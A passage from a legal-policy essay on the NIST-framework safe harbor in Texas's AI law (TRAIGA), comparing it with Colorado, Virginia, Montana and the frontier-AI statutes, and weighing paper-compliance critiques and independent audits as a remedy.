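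The attorney general can then issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, it is unclear whether he can do so without a complaint. He can ask for a general description of the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, the type of data used to train it, performance metrics, known limitations, the safeguards in place after deployment, and other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. A company that follows the AI RMF should already have most of this on file, and that may be a more practical benefit of the framework than the defense.

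If the attorney general concludes that the clinics broke the law, he must notify them in writing and identify the provisions. If he does so on March 2, 2027, the clinics have until April 30 to cure the violation and send a written statement that they have done so, documented how, and changed their policies as needed to prevent further violations. If they do all this, he cannot sue. The House version also required a company to tell the council and, where feasible, the person who complained, but the final Act does not, so the patient may never learn the outcome. Texas's cure provision has no expiry date, unlike Colorado's new one.

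The clinics could send the 40 notices late and correct their intake forms. The attorney general might argue that a notice due before treatment cannot be given afterward, so the violation is uncurable. If he rejects the cure, he can sue on or after May 1 for penalties, an injunction, and his legal and investigative costs. The clinics can ask for an expedited hearing if they believe in good faith that they did not violate the Act.

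At this point the clinics can raise the defense. If a receptionist had told a manager in January that the notices were missing, the clinics discovered the violation through feedback and do not have to show that they followed a framework. If their compliance office found the gap in its annual review of patient files, they discovered it through an internal review and, on the better reading, must show substantial compliance with a framework. The Act does not define "substantially". The clinics would probably argue that they covered the parts of the AI RMF relevant to a diagnostic tool, while the attorney general would point to any parts they skipped, especially those about informing patients.

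### What a violation costs

A company faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for failing to cure a curable violation or for breaching the written statement about a cure. An uncurable violation carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. A continued violation carries a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 a day, or $60,000 to $1.2 million over 30 days. The Act does not specify whether the daily count starts with the violation, the notice or the end of the cure period. The attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

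If each of the 40 patients counts as a separate violation, the clinics would owe $400,000 to $480,000 if the court finds the violations curable, and $3.2 million to $8 million if it does not. Capriglione told the IAPP that the Act allows penalties for each violation. His example was an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners. At the $80,000 minimum, the penalties would total $400 million. But the example does not fit the enacted text well, because a wrongful denial is not a violation without unlawful intent, and the discrimination ban exempts most insurers.

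After a court finds that a licensed business violated the Act, the agency that licenses the business can also suspend or revoke its license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000 if the attorney general recommends it. Individuals cannot sue under the Act.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Act gave the attorney general until September 1, 2026, to post a complaint page, and the office's investigative demands depend on that page. Infonaligy expected it to open on that date, and another vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *Texas TRAIGA Compliance Requirements*, describes it as live. If the page opened on the deadline and the attorney general sent a notice the same day, a complaint could have led to a lawsuit no earlier than October 31. That case would have been about five weeks old in early December, which is very little time for a court to rule on the defense.

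The attorney general was already pursuing AI companies under other laws. In September 2024 he settled with an AI health care company over allegedly false and misleading statements about its products, as Ferraro and Saber recount. In 2025 he investigated whether AI platforms misled children into believing they were receiving real therapy, according to Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers for Allegedly Misleading Children*. He was also investigating AI developers under the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's online safety.

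TRAIGA's defense applies only to "an action under this section", so it would not help a company facing claims under other laws. For example, if a chatbot misleads its users, the attorney general can bring a deception claim, which generally does not require proof of intent. Complying with the Generative AI Profile would not protect the company from liability for that claim.

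## One framework for many states, and the charge of paper compliance

A company that sells the same software nationwide would rather not run a separate AI risk program for each state. If states name the same voluntary framework in their safe harbors, they can bring their laws closer together without a binding federal rule, an approach called soft harmonization. A vendor could keep one inventory of its AI systems, one set of bias tests and one incident log, and show them to any state attorney general who asked. Legislators would not have to design technical practices, and NIST could revise the framework when the technology changed without each state having to amend its statute.

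Colorado's 2024 Act also shared some of NIST's vocabulary. Its definition of an AI system was close to the one in the AI RMF, according to an article in the National Law Review. Its defense used NIST's definitions of "adversarial testing" and "red teaming", according to the insurance publisher IRMI. If other states used those definitions too, a test that counted as red teaming in one state would probably count in the others.

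### Colorado's defense compared with Texas's

| | Colorado's 2024 defense | Texas's defense |
|---|---|---|
| Document named | Latest AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001, or an alternative at least as strict or designated by the attorney general | Latest Generative AI Profile, or another recognized AI risk-management framework |
| Degree of compliance | "In compliance with" | "Substantially complies" |
| Conduct covered | Algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, and breaches of the Act's other duties | Mostly intentional misuse, plus some duties with no intent test, such as telling patients about AI |
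| Cure | Required | Not required for the defense, though a cure within 60 days of notice prevents a suit |
| Burden of proof | On the defendant | Not stated, probably on the defendant |

A company that followed only the AI RMF could probably satisfy the framework condition in Texas, where the AI RMF counts as another recognized framework, but on a literal reading it would fail in Colorado. A company that followed only the Generative AI Profile would be in a similar position, because the Profile has no actions for many AI RMF subcategories. One program could serve both states, but to be safe, a company would have needed to build it to Colorado's stricter text by following both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

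The legal value of the same records would also differ by state. In the hiring example, the selection rates after the fix would have helped the employer show a Colorado court that it had cured the violation. In Texas, a gap in selection rates cannot by itself establish discrimination, so the employer might never need a defense. The shared framework standardizes companies' records much more than it standardizes what they may do with AI. A Texas ruling on what "substantially" means also would not bind a court in another state.

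### Virginia, Montana and the frontier laws

Virginia came close to adopting a broader version. In 2025, its legislature passed House Bill 2094, which would have presumed that a high-risk system met the bill's related requirements if it conformed to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework. That wording fits the two named frameworks badly, since neither has a test that a system can pass. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill that March, arguing that it would burden business and that existing laws already protected consumers.

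Montana's Senate Bill 212, enacted the following month, requires a deployer whose AI system controls critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy that considers the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework. Considering a framework does not give the deployer a safe harbor if something goes wrong. The same risk program might therefore be useful in both Montana and Texas, but it offers protection from liability only in Texas.

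Colorado moved away from this kind of safe harbor in 2026. Once its replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, Texas will be the only one of these four states whose AI law has a defense based on following a framework, so soft harmonization is more an idea for drafting laws than a working system.

California, New York and Illinois have built a firmer link to federal rules into their laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard, and if it does follow it, the state treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duties.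 In California and New York, this covers only critical safety incident reporting. Illinois also includes developers' safety frameworks and independent audits.

A frontier developer that elects a federal standard and then breaks it violates state law, while a Texas company that ignores the NIST framework loses at most a defense. The AI RMF would be a poor fit for the clauses that allow this election, because a voluntary list of outcomes is hard to equate with a duty to report an incident. Morrison Foerster also notes that the clauses may make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly displaces state laws.

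### What happens when NIST changes the text

Because Colorado's and Texas's defenses refer to the "latest version" of a NIST document, NIST can change the conditions of either defense without a vote in the state legislature. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its upcoming work, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that the revision is in progress.

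The affected passages include a category under Govern on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of AI. Misinformation is more prominent in the Generative AI Profile, which lists damage to information integrity as one of its twelve risks. The instruction refers only to the AI RMF, so it is unclear whether NIST will revise the Profile too.

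Deletions would generally make a defense easier to obtain because a company would have to show fewer outcomes. Deleting Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, would have mattered most for Colorado's defense. The Action Plan does not name bias testing, but if NIST had removed the measure along with the references to diversity, a company in a discrimination case could have claimed compliance with the AI RMF without having tested for discrimination.

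Additions would create the opposite problem. Suppose NIST publishes a longer Profile on March 1 and a Texas company's internal review finds a violation on March 20. The Texas clause lacks a grace period like Ohio's, which lasts one year, and does not specify whether a court should judge compliance as of the date of the violation, its discovery or the lawsuit. The word "substantially" gives a court some room to excuse a company that is still catching up.

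The framework's title may change as well. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in their nonstatutory documents. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents. By the next day, NIST had renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework". NIST uses the new term in new documents, such as a November bulletin (NIST, 2026) announcing a draft report on attacks against "SI systems". Usage still varies across the government, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

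The 2023 framework can therefore keep its title, but NIST could well call the revision an "SI" framework. A company's opponent might then argue that the new document is not a version of the one the statute names. This argument would probably fail if NIST presented the document as a successor. The federal bank regulator OCC (2026), for example, defines super intelligence in its new examiner guidance mainly as the technologies previously called "artificial intelligence". The Texas clause also accepts other recognized frameworks, so the name should matter little.

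State constitutions could matter more. Courts in many states have held that a legislature may adopt an existing federal text but not a federal agency's later revisions, because the agency would then be making state law. Some courts uphold a statute that refers to a federal text by reading it to mean the version that existed at enactment. Texas courts are especially wary of delegating power to private bodies. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a delegation to a private foundation that could collect assessments from cotton growers. An opponent could cite that case against a defense that relied on an ISO standard.

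A safe harbor is harder to challenge, though, because nobody has to follow the framework and neither NIST nor ISO can collect money or impose penalties under the Texas Act. The attorney general would have the most reason to object, but he would have to challenge a statute that his office would normally defend. And as long as the July 2024 Profile remains in place, the latest version is also the one that existed when Texas enacted the law.

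### A framework without a pass mark

Under either version, a company would probably still set its own risk tolerance. An employer can decide that a ten-point gap between groups is acceptable, measure a gap of nine points, and record a pass. The charge of paper compliance is that a safe harbor rewards the employer for complete documentation even though the rejected applicants are no better off.

Legal scholars made this argument about other fields long before states regulated AI. Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) examined areas of US law, including employment discrimination and environmental law, in which an organization can reduce its liability by showing that it has an effective internal compliance program. Krawiec found little evidence that such programs reduced misconduct. Courts and regulators can easily see whether a company has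 a policy, a training course and a compliance office, but not whether these change anyone's behavior, so a company can copy the visible parts cheaply. She concluded that the law risks deterring too little misconduct while encouraging companies to spend money on programs that do not work.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman and colleagues analyzed a random sample of more than 1,000 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the wider process in which employers devise their own forms of compliance and courts gradually accept them as what the law requires.

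The judges in that study came to defer largely on their own, but a legislature that writes a framework into a safe harbor tells judges to give it weight. The danger of deference is greatest when a judge has no other way to assess a program's quality, as with the AI RMF. Ari Waldman (2020) described a similar pattern in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, in which privacy policies, impact assessments and compliance software take the place of real protection of personal data. Vendors have an interest in selling compliance as a product, and Infonaligy's promotion of a "NIST AI RMF safe harbor" in Texas fits his account.

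Lawyers who advise companies have also criticized the AI provisions, as in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's remark about "papering defenses" in Colorado. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to AI companies "checking their own homework", which they think has a poor record in other industries.

Research on environmental management gives the critics only partial support. ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, also certifies an organization's management system and sets no limit on how much the organization may pollute. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities that joined ISO 14001 later complied better with the law than comparable facilities that did not. Well-run facilities may be more likely to seek certification,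 so the researchers modeled the decision to join along with its effects. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide, but it counts against the view that management standards are only for show.

Certificates can also hide large differences. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard thoroughly performed better environmentally than those that did so superficially. A court that accepted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as sufficient proof of compliance could miss that an AI company had implemented that standard only superficially.

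### How far the statutes guard against it

A cure requirement is the best protection against paper compliance because it makes a company change more than its records. Colorado's affirmative defense had this requirement, so the defense would have failed for an employer with excellent records but an unrepaired hiring tool. The charge of paper compliance applies better to Colorado's presumption of reasonable care, which did not require a cure.

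Critics who charge paper compliance have a stronger case in Texas, because its defense doesn't require a company to cure the violation. They would be almost entirely right if a court held that following a framework is a complete defense by itself. The state's 60-day cure period still gives companies a reason to fix violations.

The burden of proof gives less protection than it seems to. A company that bears it cannot simply assert that it follows the AI RMF, but if it has no threshold to meet, a thick file and a well-paid expert witness may be enough. Edelman's findings suggest that judges will defer in this situation.

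Records are more useful when a regulator can compare them with results. The Colorado and Texas statutes both let the attorney general demand records, though in Texas probably only after a complaint. If a company's memo sets the acceptable gap at five points and its log shows a gap of twelve points for six months, those records become evidence against the company. Some companies may respond by testing less or writing less down. Colorado limited that temptation by requiring annual reviews, but Texas has no general duty to test.

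Both states also preserve claims under other laws, so a person harmed by a company with perfect AI RMF records can still sue and win. But that person may not know AI played any part in the decision.

### Independent audit as a remedy

Neither state made an outside audit a condition of its defense. An audit could help with the weakness Krawiec identified, since an expert with access to the system can check whether a bias test was sound or a shutdown mechanism works. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to interview staff and see non-public information such as model internals, training processes and governance records. They also want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria. Otherwise, an auditor might only confirm that the company's nine-point gap was below the company's own ten-point limit.

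The proposal has four assurance levels. At the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors have more access and examine more of the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". An audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a system changes, so its conclusions should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A safe harbor that accepted a certificate for three years would need a similar rule.

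Who pays the auditor may matter as much as what the auditor examines. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

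Companies usually choose and pay the bodies that certify them to ISO/IEC 42001, as the Gujarat plants once chose and paid their auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also urge work on other ways to pay for audits. These safeguards would be expensive for a small employer that bought one hiring tool, so a state might require the audit from the tool's developer and let deployers rely on it. But the developer's auditor could not see how each employer used the tool, and the state would still have to decide how large a gap between groups was too large.
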